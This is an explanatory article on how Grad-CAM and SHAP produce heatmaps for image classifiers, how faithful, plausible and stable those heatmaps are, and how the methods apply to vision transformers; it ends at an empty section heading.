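# Grad-CAM and SHAP as explanations of image classifiers: how they work, how far they can be trusted and whether they help people

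## What does a heatmap over an image claim to show?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "husky" or "pneumonia". Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of internal numbers, and reading those numbers doesn't show why a picture got its label. Grad-CAM (2016) and SHAP (2017) are two widely used methods for answering part of that question. Both give each part of the picture an attribution, which is a score for that part's share in one prediction. Software then overlays the attributions on the picture as colours, usually with red for the highest, to make a heatmap, which many researchers call a "saliency map".

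### From pixels to class scores

A computer stores a grey picture N pixels wide and high as a grid of N × N brightness values, and a colour picture as three such grids. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) treats a classifier as a function from such a grid to a list of numbers, one for each possible class.

A convolutional network computes this function in layers. The first layer has a set of filters, each a small grid of weights, perhaps three pixels by three. The network slides each filter across the picture and, at every position, multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. These sums form a feature map, which has high values wherever the picture resembles the filter's pattern. One filter may respond to vertical edges and another to patches of orange. The next layer applies its own filters to all the feature maps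 together, so it can respond to combinations, such as two edges that meet in a corner. A few layers later, the combinations can be as complex as an ear or a wheel.

The grids also shrink along the way. In VGG-16, which many of the older studies use, the last convolutional layer produces maps of 14 × 14 cells for a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, so each cell corresponds to a block of 16 × 16 pixels. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) expected these last maps to offer the best compromise for an explanation, because they come late enough to respond to parts of objects but still have a spatial layout, which later layers discard.

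Those remaining layers produce one number per class, the class score or logit. The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by the formula P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k), where S_c is the score of class c and the sum runs over all classes. It matters whether an explanation is about the score or the probability, because a class's probability also depends on the scores of the other classes. Suppose "husky" scores 6, "wolf" scores 5 and everything else is negligible. The probability of "husky" is then 73 per cent. If the wolf score drops to 3, it rises to 95 per cent, although the husky score has not changed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the raw scores for this reason, and Grad-CAM also starts from the score before the softmax.

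The other component is the gradient of a class score, which gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Simonyan and colleagues motivated its use with a simple case. If the score were a weighted sum of pixel values, S_c(I) = w·I + b, the size of each weight in w would be that pixel's importance. A weighted sum approximates a deep network's score only near a particular image I₀, and the weights of that approximation are the gradient, w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀. One backward pass computes them all. Drawing their absolute values as an image gave some of the first heatmaps for convolutional networks.

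A gradient measures only the effect of very slight changes to the pixels, so it can miss the effect of larger ones. If a network's response to snow has levelled off, a little more or less snow makes no difference, and the gradient at the snowy pixels is close to zero. Replacing all the snow with grass could still change the label.

Many image classifiers since 2020 use no convolutions. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, classifies images very well when it receives a picture as a sequence of patches. The network cuts a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 × 16, flattens each patch into a list of numbers, and converts the list into a vector that it handles like a word in a sentence (*Neural World Models for Computer Vision*, 2023). Further layers then mix information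 among the patches, and after a few rounds a patch's vector may carry information from anywhere in the picture. A vision transformer has class scores and gradients but no convolutional feature maps. A method that relies on feature maps therefore needs some adapting, while one that only hides parts of the picture and records the score can be used unchanged.

### One prediction, explained afterwards

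Grad-CAM and SHAP both explain a classifier after training, without changing it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues call such methods post-hoc in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), in contrast to models simple enough to read directly, like a short decision tree. A heatmap is also local, meaning it concerns one prediction for one picture. It may not apply to another picture, even one of the same dog.

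Wang and colleagues point out a basic difficulty with heatmaps. An image with d pixels needs d attributions, but there is only one prediction to derive them from, so infinitely many sets of attributions would fit. There are also no known correct attributions to check them against. Each method therefore needs extra rules to choose one set. Grad-CAM weights the feature maps by gradients, while SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide up the prediction. Two methods can thus produce different heatmaps for the same prediction even when both are implemented correctly.

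Viewers still have to interpret the colours, as in a well-known example from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, an attribution method related to SHAP. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like. When it classified a husky on snow as a wolf, LIME's heatmap marked the snow.

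When a viewer sees that photograph with the snow in red, the most modest reading is that the classifier used the snow, which is true here because the researchers arranged it. A stronger reading is that the answer would change if the snow were gone, but that depends on what replaces it. This classifier also responded to pale ground, so it might well still answer "wolf" if the snow were painted grey, though not if it were replaced with green grass. Someone who has used software that draws boxes around objects may take the red to mean "the wolf is here", although there is no wolf in the photograph. Finally, a crisp patch of red can make the label look well founded, even though the label here is wrong.

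A viewer cannot get any of these readings from the colours alone. *See What I Mean?* (2025) proposes a psychological model of how people understand explanations and illustrates it with a picture of a tench, a kind of fish. The viewer notices the most prominent red region, interprets it using what they know about heatmaps in general, and then adds what they know about the classifier, its training data and the explanation method. On this account, a good part of the meaning comes from the viewer, and a viewer who lacks that knowledge will presumably fill the gap with something else.

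Even the modest reading leaves out how a network uses the highlighted part of an image, as Rudin (2018) objected in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She shows a dog photograph with two heatmaps, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", that look essentially the same. This example counts less against Grad-CAM than against some other methods. Selvaraju and colleagues showed a photograph of a cat and a dog in which the "cat" map covers only the cat and the "dog" map only the dog. The two examples aren't directly comparable, though, because both animals appear in that photograph, while there is no flute in Rudin's. Her main point also still applies to Grad-CAM, since red on a dog's face does not show whether the network relied on the ears, the fur or the expression.

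The question is also ambiguous. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between "Why husky?", "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and "Why dog?". Fur texture may be a good answer to the second question but irrelevant to the third. A standard Grad-CAM heatmap addresses the first, so a viewer with one of the others in mind can easily misread it.

### Four ways for a heatmap to be good

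Faithfulness is how well a heatmap reflects what the classifier uses. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) gives a demanding definition for images, under which the map should identify all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others.

Plausibility is how well the map matches what a person would point to. A map is stable if it changes little when the input, the random seed or the training run changes but the prediction stays the same. A map is useful if seeing it helps a particular person do a particular task better, such as predicting the classifier's next answer or catching its mistakes.

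It is easy to invent heatmaps that have one of these virtues and lack the rest.

- A classifier's "husky" score depends on faint specks of camera noise, different specks in every photograph, and the map marks exactly those specks. It is faithful. No person would point there, a second shot of the same dog gives a completely different map, and an owner wondering whether to believe the label learns nothing.
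- A drawing program with no connection to the classifier reddens some part of the dog that people like to point to, the muzzle on one run and the ears on the next. The classifier, meanwhile, uses the snow. The map is plausible and that is all.
- A program paints the same red disc in the top left corner of every picture. Nothing could be more stable.
- Red blotches land at random, many of them when the label is right and few when it is wrong. A viewer who catches on will outperform one with no map, though the blotches have nothing to do with how the classifier works.

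The last case adapts an example from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which discusses text classifiers. In their version, the fake explanation marks random meaningful words when the output is correct and random punctuation when it isn't. They concluded that users performing better with an explanation is not evidence that it is faithful. They also argued that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who already knew how the model worked wouldn't need one. Asking experts whether a heatmap looks right therefore measures how plausible it is rather than how faithful.

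Experiments also show a gap between plausibility and faithfulness. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained classifiers on small pictures of clothing with a planted shortcut, such as a coloured square in the corner, that usually indicated the label. Some training runs included a penalty that pushed the attributions onto the clothing. This raised the plausibility score by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on pictures where the shortcut no longer worked rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on pictures with the background masked out raised that accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points on average. Neither higher plausibility nor higher accuracy reliably came with more faithful heatmaps. A classifier can therefore learn to produce attributions that people find plausible while still relying on the shortcut.

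Stability is easy to measure, but it is an unreliable stand-in for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg identify the assumption behind using it this way, which is that a model that gives similar answers to similar inputs also reasoned similarly. If so, an explanation that changes a lot between those inputs must be wrong somewhere. The camera-noise classifier is a counterexample to that assumption. Stability is even weaker evidence that an explanation is faithful, because smoothing and similar techniques can make explanations steadier without keeping them faithful, as *φ-Table* (2025) notes. Good stability scores also don't show that people understand the map, which *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) treats as a separate question to put to human participants.

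A heatmap probably cannot be perfectly faithful. Selvaraju and colleagues granted that a fully faithful explanation of a deep network would be the entire description of the network, which nobody could read. Rudin, a critic of the field, makes a similar point and concludes that people should use simpler models for high-stakes decisions. A heatmap also gives each region a single number, which works best if the regions contribute independently. If a classifier answers "wolf" only when snow and pointed ears occur together, two separate numbers cannot show that it needs both. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model, task or kind of input. That seems the sensible standard for Grad-CAM and SHAP.

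### Where the two methods came from and who uses them

Selvaraju and colleagues developed Grad-CAM to extend an earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM), which worked only for networks with a particular final structure. Grad-CAM uses gradients to work on a much wider range of convolutional networks without retraining them. SHAP was introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which showed that six existing explanation methods, including LIME, all approximate a prediction by adding up one contribution per feature. The paper also showed that Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, are the only contributions of this form with three properties that Lundberg and Lee considered desirable. SHAP applies to any kind of input. For an image, the features are usually segments, which are patches that SHAP keeps or removes as a unit.

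Grad-CAM is now far more common than SHAP for images, at least in medicine, where most of the counts have been done. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, a 2026 review, found Grad-CAM and its relatives in 21 of 32 studies and SHAP-based methods in two. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* (2026) found Grad-CAM in 31 of 127 studies and SHAP in three. *Capsule Neural Networks with Bayesian Optimization for Pediatric Pneumonia Detection* (2025) calls Grad-CAM the de facto standard for medical images and notes that people use SHAP mostly on tables of data. Many studies use neither. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found an explanation method of any kind in only 40 of 213 studies.

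*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compares Grad-CAM with a later variant, Grad-CAM++. The Grad-CAM++ maps were neater and fit tightly around the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and a bit beyond. The paper keeps Grad-CAM because its sign-recognition network uses evidence from the whole hand.

That kind of care looks rare. Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, reviewed 61 studies from 2022 to 2026. Grad-CAM accounted for 36 of the 76 uses of an explanation method, and SHAP for six. Researchers in 56 of the studies checked, mostly by eye, whether the explanation fell on sensible anatomy. One study measured whether clinicians trusted the explanations, and none tested whether the explanations were faithful.

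## How does Grad-CAM compute its heatmap?

Grad-CAM starts from one picture, one class and one layer of the network, usually the last convolutional layer. The software runs the picture through the network and keeps the chosen layer's feature maps A¹, A², … and the class score S_c. A backward pass then computes the gradient of S_c with respect to every cell of every feature map. Grad-CAM stops at the feature maps, whereas Simonyan and colleagues had earlier followed the gradient back to the pixels.

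Each feature map now gets a single weight, the average of its gradients:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂S_c/∂A^k_ij

Here k numbers the feature maps, i and j run over the rows and columns of the grid, and Z is the number of cells. VGG-16 has 512 feature maps of 14 × 14 cells in its last convolutional layer, so this step boils about 100,000 gradients down to 512 weights. Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative results to zero, an operation with the name ReLU:

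L_c = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

The software enlarges this small grid to the size of the picture by interpolating between cells, then turns the numbers into colours. The whole process takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. *Learn to Rank* (2026), which compares attribution methods on a vision transformer, timed Grad-CAM at 0.014 seconds.

Selvaraju and colleagues used a ReLU to remove the negative values because they expected these values to belong to other objects in the picture. They tested this by drawing a box around the highlighted area and comparing it with the object's true position in ImageNet photographs. The error rate was 59.65 per cent with the ReLU and 74.98 per cent without it. This is a good reason to use the ReLU for finding objects, but a weaker one for using it in an explanation, since a classifier may well use something other than the object, and the ReLU also discards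 any evidence against the class. Flipping the sign of the gradients recovers some of that evidence by marking regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the class.

Enlarging the grid adds no detail. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, ResNet-50 produces a grid of 7 × 7 cells, so the heatmap consists of 49 numbers, each for a block of 32 × 32 pixels. A dog's collar and the fur around it often get nearly the same colour. VGG-16's grid has four times as many cells, yet Selvaraju and colleagues found that its maps missed bicycles, probably because the frames are too thin. The soft edges of a typical heatmap come from the interpolation and don't show where the network's evidence ends.

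### Why it averages the gradients

The averaging makes most sense in light of the older method, CAM. Some networks end by averaging each of the last feature maps into one number and feeding these averages into a linear layer. With w_k for the weight that the linear layer gives to feature map k, and leaving out a constant, the class score is

S_c = Σ_k w_k · (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j A^k_ij = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j (Σ_k w_k A^k_ij)

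The right-hand side reorders the sums to show that each cell has its own score, Σ_k w_k A^k_ij, and that the class score is the mean of these scores. CAM draws the cell scores as a heatmap. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, uses the same identity to ask which class each cell would be assigned on its own.

In such a network the gradient at every cell of feature map k is w_k/Z. The average of these gradients, which Grad-CAM uses as its weight, is therefore also w_k/Z, and apart from the ReLU, Grad-CAM's map is the CAM map divided by Z. This difference disappears when the software scales the colours. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets are all networks of this kind. VGG-16 is not, and to use CAM on it researchers had to replace its final layers and retrain it, which lowered its accuracy by about three percentage points. Grad-CAM doesn't require retraining, but the algebra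 above does not apply to a network like VGG-16.

### Where the average goes wrong

Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each feature map, so its heatmap can peak at a cell that has no effect on the score. For example, a network might have one feature map of four cells, with 4 and 0 in the top row and 0 and 2 in the bottom row, and a score equal to twice the bottom-right cell. The gradient is then 2 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere, which averages to 0.5. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole feature map by 0.5, so the heatmap is 2 at the top left and 1 at the bottom right, even though only the bottom-right cell affects the score.

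In a second network with the same feature map, the score is twice the average of the four cells. Grad-CAM produces the same heatmap, which is correct for this network.

| | Score is twice the bottom-right cell | Score is twice the average |
|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 4, 0 / 0, 2 | 4, 0 / 0, 2 |
| Score | 4 | 3 |
| Gradients | 0, 0 / 0, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 / 0.5, 0.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 2, 0 / 0, 1 | 2, 0 / 0, 1 |
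| Cell-by-cell product | 0, 0 / 0, 4 | 2, 0 / 0, 1 |

The last row is the remedy that Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed. HiResCAM skips the averaging, multiplies each cell by its own gradient and adds up the results over the feature maps:

H_c = Σ_k (∂S_c/∂A^k) ⊙ A^k

where ⊙ means multiplication cell by cell. In both columns of the table, HiResCAM's four values add up to the score.

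Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM's value at each position is exactly what that position adds to the score if the last feature maps feed straight into one fully connected layer. The score is then a weighted sum of all the cells in those maps, plus a constant. Each cell has its own weight, which is also the gradient at that cell. Grad-CAM has no such guarantee, because it replaces all the weights belonging to a feature map with their average.

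How much this matters depends on the network's final layers. For a ResNet or DenseNet with average pooling, the two methods give identical maps at the last convolutional layer, so Grad-CAM has the guarantee there too. For a network that ends in several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, neither method has it. Only HiResCAM has the guarantee when the network ends in a single fully connected layer with no pooling before it. Draelos and Carin had to modify ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 to compare the methods on ordinary photographs.

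With those networks, Grad-CAM differed from the true contributions of the cells for all 20 kinds of object in the PASCAL VOC photographs, while HiResCAM's error was zero, as the proof guarantees. 42 crowd workers also compared pairs of maps without knowing which method had made them. For most kinds of object, they more often picked Grad-CAM's map as the bigger, the rounder and the more focused on the object, so the less accurate map looked more plausible. For two lung abnormalities in chest CT scans, Draelos and Carin show that HiResCAM marked the lungs while Grad-CAM, applied to the same network and scan, marked the heart and the body wall. A radiologist could have rejected the network because of a fault in the heatmap.

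Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, measured the error in a VGG-type network. They cut the connections from the bottom nine of the 14 rows of the last feature maps, so that the bottom 24 per cent of the picture could not influence the score. The network still learned to classify ImageNet pictures reasonably well, with the right label among its top five predictions 87 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave it 200 pictures, each with one animal in that bottom strip and another of the same kind above it.

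Any colour in the strip is a mistake, so a correct map would have 0 per cent of its colour there. Grad-CAM put about 22 per cent there, measured by dividing the Euclidean norm of the strip by that of the whole map. A completely even map would score 49 per cent, so Grad-CAM did favour the part of the image that counted.

HiResCAM got zero. It also left the bottom 61 per cent of the picture blank, although the network could use more than half of that area, because a cell in the last layer gathers information from well beyond its own block of pixels. The five connected rows of cells lie over roughly the top third of the picture but respond to pixels much further down. HiResCAM's guarantee, where it holds, likewise covers only the cells of the grid, not the pixels underneath them.

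### Guided Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++

Selvaraju and colleagues also proposed Guided Grad-CAM to compensate for the heatmap's coarse grid. It multiplies the enlarged heatmap, pixel by pixel, with the output of Guided Backpropagation, a method that traces gradients back to the pixels. At each ReLU, the ordinary backward pass blocks the gradient where the input was negative. Guided Backpropagation also blocks negative gradients, as Wang and colleagues explain, so it cannot show anything that counts against the class. Its pictures are sharp but nearly the same for "cat" and "dog". When the two outputs are multiplied for the class "cat", Grad-CAM confines the picture to the cat and Guided Backpropagation adds details such as stripes, ears and eyes.

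This detail probably doesn't explain much. Draelos and Carin cite work showing that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input picture, and Guided Grad-CAM failed randomisation tests that plain Grad-CAM passed. Crisp stripes on a cat may therefore come more from the photograph than from the classifier.

Grad-CAM++ changes the weights instead. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2018), in *Grad-CAM++*, noticed that Grad-CAM often highlights only one of several dogs in a picture, or only part of a snake. They explained this with an invented example. An object triggers three feature maps, in 15, 4 and 2 cells out of 80, and the gradient is 1 wherever a feature map is active. Grad-CAM's weights are then 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest part comes out more than seven times fainter than the largest, although each active cell matters equally to the score. Grad-CAM++ uses a weighted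 sum of the positive gradients:

w_k = Σ_i Σ_j a^k_ij · ReLU(∂Y_c/∂A^k_ij), with Y_c = exp(S_c)

The coefficients a^k_ij come from second and third derivatives. Their general formula is complicated, but it simplifies if only linear and ReLU layers follow the feature maps. Each coefficient is then 1/(2 + g · ΣA^k), where g is the gradient of S_c at the cell and ΣA^k is the sum of all values in the feature map. A gradient therefore counts for less in a feature map with a lot of activity, which helps small parts of an object show up.

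Grad-CAM++ still gives each feature map only one weight, so the averaging error remains. In the four-cell example, it again multiplies 4, 0 / 0, 2 by a single number and puts the peak on the cell that does not affect the score. In the dead-strip experiment, it did worse than Grad-CAM, at about 29 per cent. A heatmap that covers the whole snake is also a better explanation than a partial one only if the network used the whole snake and not just the head.

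### Layer, class and colours

The formulas work for any convolutional layer, and an earlier layer would give a finer grid. Selvaraju and colleagues tried earlier layers in AlexNet and VGG-16, and the maps for "tiger cat" located the cat steadily less well the closer the layer was to the input, because early layers detect simple patterns that a cat shares with much else in the picture. In a ResNet with 200 layers, neighbouring layers gave similar maps, but the map changed abruptly wherever the network shrinks its grid, and in the earlier stages it no longer highlighted the right animal. The equivalence with CAM and the guarantee for HiResCAM also hold only at the last convolutional layer.

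Grad-CAM can produce a heatmap for any class, however unlikely, because choosing another class changes only the weights on the feature maps, not the maps themselves. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a boxer dog and a cat, imperceptibly to people, until VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999 and gave "boxer" a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. Grad-CAM's heatmap for "boxer" still marked the dog. The researchers took this as a sign that the method is robust to such manipulation, and it does show that the dog's features were still present inside the network. But a viewer cannot tell from the heatmap that the network gave "boxer" almost no probability.

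Part of the reason is the colour scale. Before drawing a heatmap, software usually rescales it so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1:

(L − min L) / (max L − min L)

Once scaled, a map with a peak of 0.01 and another with a peak of 10 look the same if their shapes agree, and each has a bright red spot. Readers therefore can't tell from the redness of two published heatmaps which classifier had the stronger evidence. The peak values that scaling removes can be useful. In one test, Selvaraju and colleagues took the network's five most likely classes for a picture and used the unscaled peak of each map to decide whether the object was there. Grad-CAM correctly rejected a class or located its object 70.58 per cent of the time, against 60.30 per cent for a competing method.

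### Vision transformers

Using Grad-CAM on a vision transformer requires a substitute for the feature maps. The common model ViT-B/16 has 196 patch vectors, or tokens, and a class token, an extra vector that gathers information for the final label. The usual adaptation drops the class token and arranges the patch vectors in a 14 × 14 grid, in the order of their patches. Each vector has 768 entries, and Grad-CAM treats the values of each entry across the grid as a feature map.

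Even then, several choices remain. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) list six places in each transformer block where one can take the values. The weights can come from the gradients of the patch tokens or from the gradient of the class token, and ViT-B/16 has 12 blocks. They calculated that this model alone offers well over 100 plausible versions of Grad-CAM, and they drew the maps for a photograph of a terrier. Some maps marked the dog, some marked the surroundings, and a few looked almost like a negative of the dog.

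At the very end of the network, the maps that used patch gradients were nearly blank because only the class token goes on to the layer that computes the class scores. Changing a patch token at that point has no effect on the scores, so its gradient is zero. A popular software package, pytorch-grad-cam, takes the values from an earlier step, before the block's attention mixes the tokens. Some choices matter less. *LeGrad* (2024) tried Grad-CAM on a ViT-B with and without the class token in the gradient calculation and found only a marginal difference.

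Most researchers don't report what they chose. Wall and colleagues read 175 papers that used Grad-CAM or a close relative on transformers. In 101 of them, the only methods cited were designed for convolutional networks, and just 26 justified the adaptation or cited work that did. Readers of the other papers often cannot tell which of the many possible maps a paper shows, or whether the researchers picked the one that looked best. Wall and colleagues ask researchers to state the layer, the values they used, the score they differentiated and how they turned the result back into a grid, but they don't recommend a particular version.

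Attention mixes information between patches, so a background token may carry evidence about the dog. Karjauv tested this with two transformer-based classifiers, Swin and MaxViT, which end in average pooling and so have exact cell scores. In about 90 per cent of ImageNet pictures, the object's class had the highest score in at least one background cell. The figure fell to between 36 and 38 per cent when Karjauv hid the object, so much of the evidence in those cells must have come from the object. For three convolutional networks, the figure was between 35 and 55 per cent with the object visible and fell less steeply when it was hidden. A CAM map of Swin can therefore divide the score exactly among the cells and still highlight a patch of grass that contributed no evidence of its own.

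Some transformers also produce a few tokens with abnormally large values. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) found them mainly in uniform areas such as plain backgrounds, where they receive much of the class token's attention. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) reports that these tokens keep less information about their own patch, and that some models, such as the small version of DINOv2, don't have them in their feature maps. Since Grad-CAM multiplies weights by token values, such a token could produce a bright spot on empty sky, although neither paper is about Grad-CAM.

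Tests of whether the maps reflect what transformers use have given mixed results. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) deleted pixels from images of silicon wafers, starting with the most highlighted, and measured how quickly the classifier's output fell. A lower score means a faster fall and a better map. Grad-CAM on the last layer of a small transformer scored 0.492, no better than deleting pixels at random (0.480), while attention rollout, a method built for transformers, scored 0.221. Grad-CAM also scored between 0.495 and 0.525 on convolutional networks in the same study, so adapting it to transformers can't fully explain its poor result.

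On ImageNet, *Learn to Rank* found Grad-CAM's maps of ViT-B/16 more informative. Accuracy averaged 33 per cent when the most highlighted regions were deleted first and 58 per cent when the least highlighted were deleted first. If the maps had nothing to do with the classifier, the order should have made little difference. The wafer and ImageNet studies used different models and pictures and perhaps different versions of Grad-CAM, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

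The location of the highlighted area does not show whether a map is faithful to the model either. *Seeing Isn't Always Believing* (Panboonyuen, 2026) compared maps for lung CT scans and found that those from ViT-B/16, a transformer, marked tumours more precisely than those from four convolutional networks, but it concluded that Grad-CAM is less faithful for the transformer.

Broader comparisons suggest that the type of transformer matters. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) ran 13 attribution methods on eight networks and found that Grad-CAM and its relatives had limited robustness on transformers in which every patch can attend to every other. *HiLRP* (2026) tested 14 methods on ten architectures to see whether the attributions add up properly and whether they agree with Shapley values. Grad-CAM failed both tests on transformers with linear attention, a form of attention that needs less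 computation. Only the method that *HiLRP* introduces passed for every type, so an independent comparison would be useful.

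## How are Shapley values computed for an image?

SHAP removes segments of an image and records how the class score changes. The segments left visible form a coalition, a term from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. For an image, the segments correspond to the employees and the class score to the profit.

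### Dividing the score

Let v(S) be the class score when only the segments in coalition S are visible. The Shapley value of segment i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where M is the number of segments and the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i. The difference on the right is what segment i adds to S. The fraction is the share of all M! orderings in which exactly the segments in S come before i. So if the segments appear one by one in random order, φ_i is the average change in the score at the moment segment i appears.

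Suppose a photograph of a dog is divided into three segments: the head, the body and the background. The "dog" score is 0.1 when SHAP has removed all three, 0.5 with only the head visible, 0.3 with only the body and 0.9 with both. The background never changes the score. If the head is added before the body, it raises the score from 0.1 to 0.5, a gain of 0.4. If it is added after the body, it raises the score from 0.3 to 0.9, a gain of 0.6. Each case covers half of the six possible orders of adding the segments, so the head's Shapley value is the average, 0.5. The body's gains are 0.2 and 0.4, so its value is 0.3, and the background's is 0. The three values add up to 0.8, the difference between the score with all segments visible (0.9) and the score with none (0.1).

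Simpler rules give credits that don't add up like this. Removing one segment at a time from the full picture would credit the head with 0.6 and the body with 0.4, for a total that is 0.2 too high. Showing one segment at a time would credit them with 0.4 and 0.2, for a total that is 0.2 too low. The head and body are worth 0.2 more together than separately, and the Shapley rule splits that surplus equally between them.

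Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only attributions that meet three requirements. They considered explanations that start from a constant φ_0, here the score of the empty picture, and add one number for each visible segment. Local accuracy requires the total to equal the classifier's score for the full picture, as in 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.9. Missingness requires that a feature absent from the input gets an attribution of zero. This matters little for photographs, where every segment is present at the start, but the proof depends on it. Consistency requires that if a segment adds at least as much to every coalition under a new classifier as under the old one, its attribution does not go down. The uniqueness theorem builds on a 1985 result by Peyton Young.

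The rule also seems to match how people share out credit, at least in simple cases. Lundberg and Lee told 52 people a story about three men who answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and won $5, a prize based only on the best score. Shapley values give the men $3, $2 and nothing. In this story and a similar one about symptoms of an illness, people's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with other methods.

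However, the theorem applies only once the game is fixed, and researchers must first choose how to divide the image into segments and what to put in place of the segments SHAP removes. Chen, Covert and colleagues point out that each way of removing features creates its own game, whose Shapley values satisfy all the requirements. Two researchers who make different choices can therefore get different maps from the same classifier and photograph, because each map is the unique solution only for its own game.

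### Sampling coalitions

Three segments make eight coalitions, which a computer can easily try. A vision transformer's 196 patches make 2¹⁹⁶, or about 10⁵⁹, which would take about 3 × 10⁴² years to try at a billion per second. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general. A fast exact method for every classifier is therefore very unlikely, and nearly all SHAP heatmaps are estimates. Chen, Covert and colleagues counted 24 estimation algorithms, and a caption that only reads "SHAP" could refer to several of them.

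Permutation sampling follows the definition most closely. The software shuffles the segments, starts from the empty picture and reveals them one at a time, running the classifier after each step. It credits each change in the score to the segment just revealed. It repeats this with new orderings and averages the results. With 196 patches, one ordering takes about 200 runs of the classifier. The values always add up to the difference between the scores for the full and empty pictures, because every ordering starts at one and ends at the other. The method makes no further assumptions about the classifier, but the values are noisy when there are few orderings.

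Using each ordering in reverse as well improves the estimate with little extra computation. In the dog example, the order H, B, G gives the head 0.4 and the body 0.4, while the reverse gives the head 0.6 and the body 0.2. The averages, 0.5 and 0.3, are exactly right in this case, but in general pairing opposite orderings only reduces the noise.

Kernel SHAP uses linear regression instead. It draws a sample of coalitions, runs the classifier on each, and looks for the numbers φ_0, φ_1, …, φ_M for which φ_0 plus the numbers of the visible segments comes closest to the score. LIME fits the same kind of equation, but its creators chose by rule of thumb how much each coalition should count. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression returns the Shapley values if the weight of a coalition is

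π(S) = (M − 1) / [C(M, |S|) · |S| · (M − |S|)]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. For the empty and the full picture the weight is infinite, which means in practice that the fit must match those two scores exactly. In between, the formula favours the extremes. With 196 patches, all the coalitions with one visible patch together count about 49 times as much as all those with half the patches visible.

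For the dog, a regression on all eight coalitions again gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0. It predicts a score of 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 for the head alone, but the classifier gives 0.5. Local accuracy guarantees a match only for the full picture, so the predicted score can differ from the classifier's for other coalitions.

Kernel SHAP runs the classifier once per sampled coalition. In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) found that the method needed more than 100,000 samples to converge for a transformer with 196 patches. Many studies use far fewer. A recent comparison, for example, used at most 1,024 coalitions per picture, though it divided the picture into only about 50 segments. If the sample is too small, a second run can produce a visibly different map. Some versions of Kernel SHAP push small attributions towards zero, which makes the estimates less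 noisy but biased.

Neither method is always more efficient. When Chen, Covert and colleagues tested several estimators on tables of data, a version of Kernel SHAP with paired samples converged fastest for 10 and 79 features. For 280 features, the fastest estimators took more samples for the features whose contributions varied most. Many of the 280 features probably mattered little, and the same may be true of the background patches in a photograph.

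Another way to reduce the computation is to use only coalitions of nearby segments. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, place the segments on a grid and compute each cell's value from coalitions of that cell and its neighbours, with everything further away removed. A cell and its four direct neighbours form 32 coalitions, few enough to evaluate them all. C-Shapley also skips coalitions whose cells don't touch. The results come close to the true Shapley values if distant cells add little once the neighbouring ones are visible. A classifier that responds only to ears at one end of the picture together with a tail at the other would probably break that assumption.

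### Partition SHAP and Owen values

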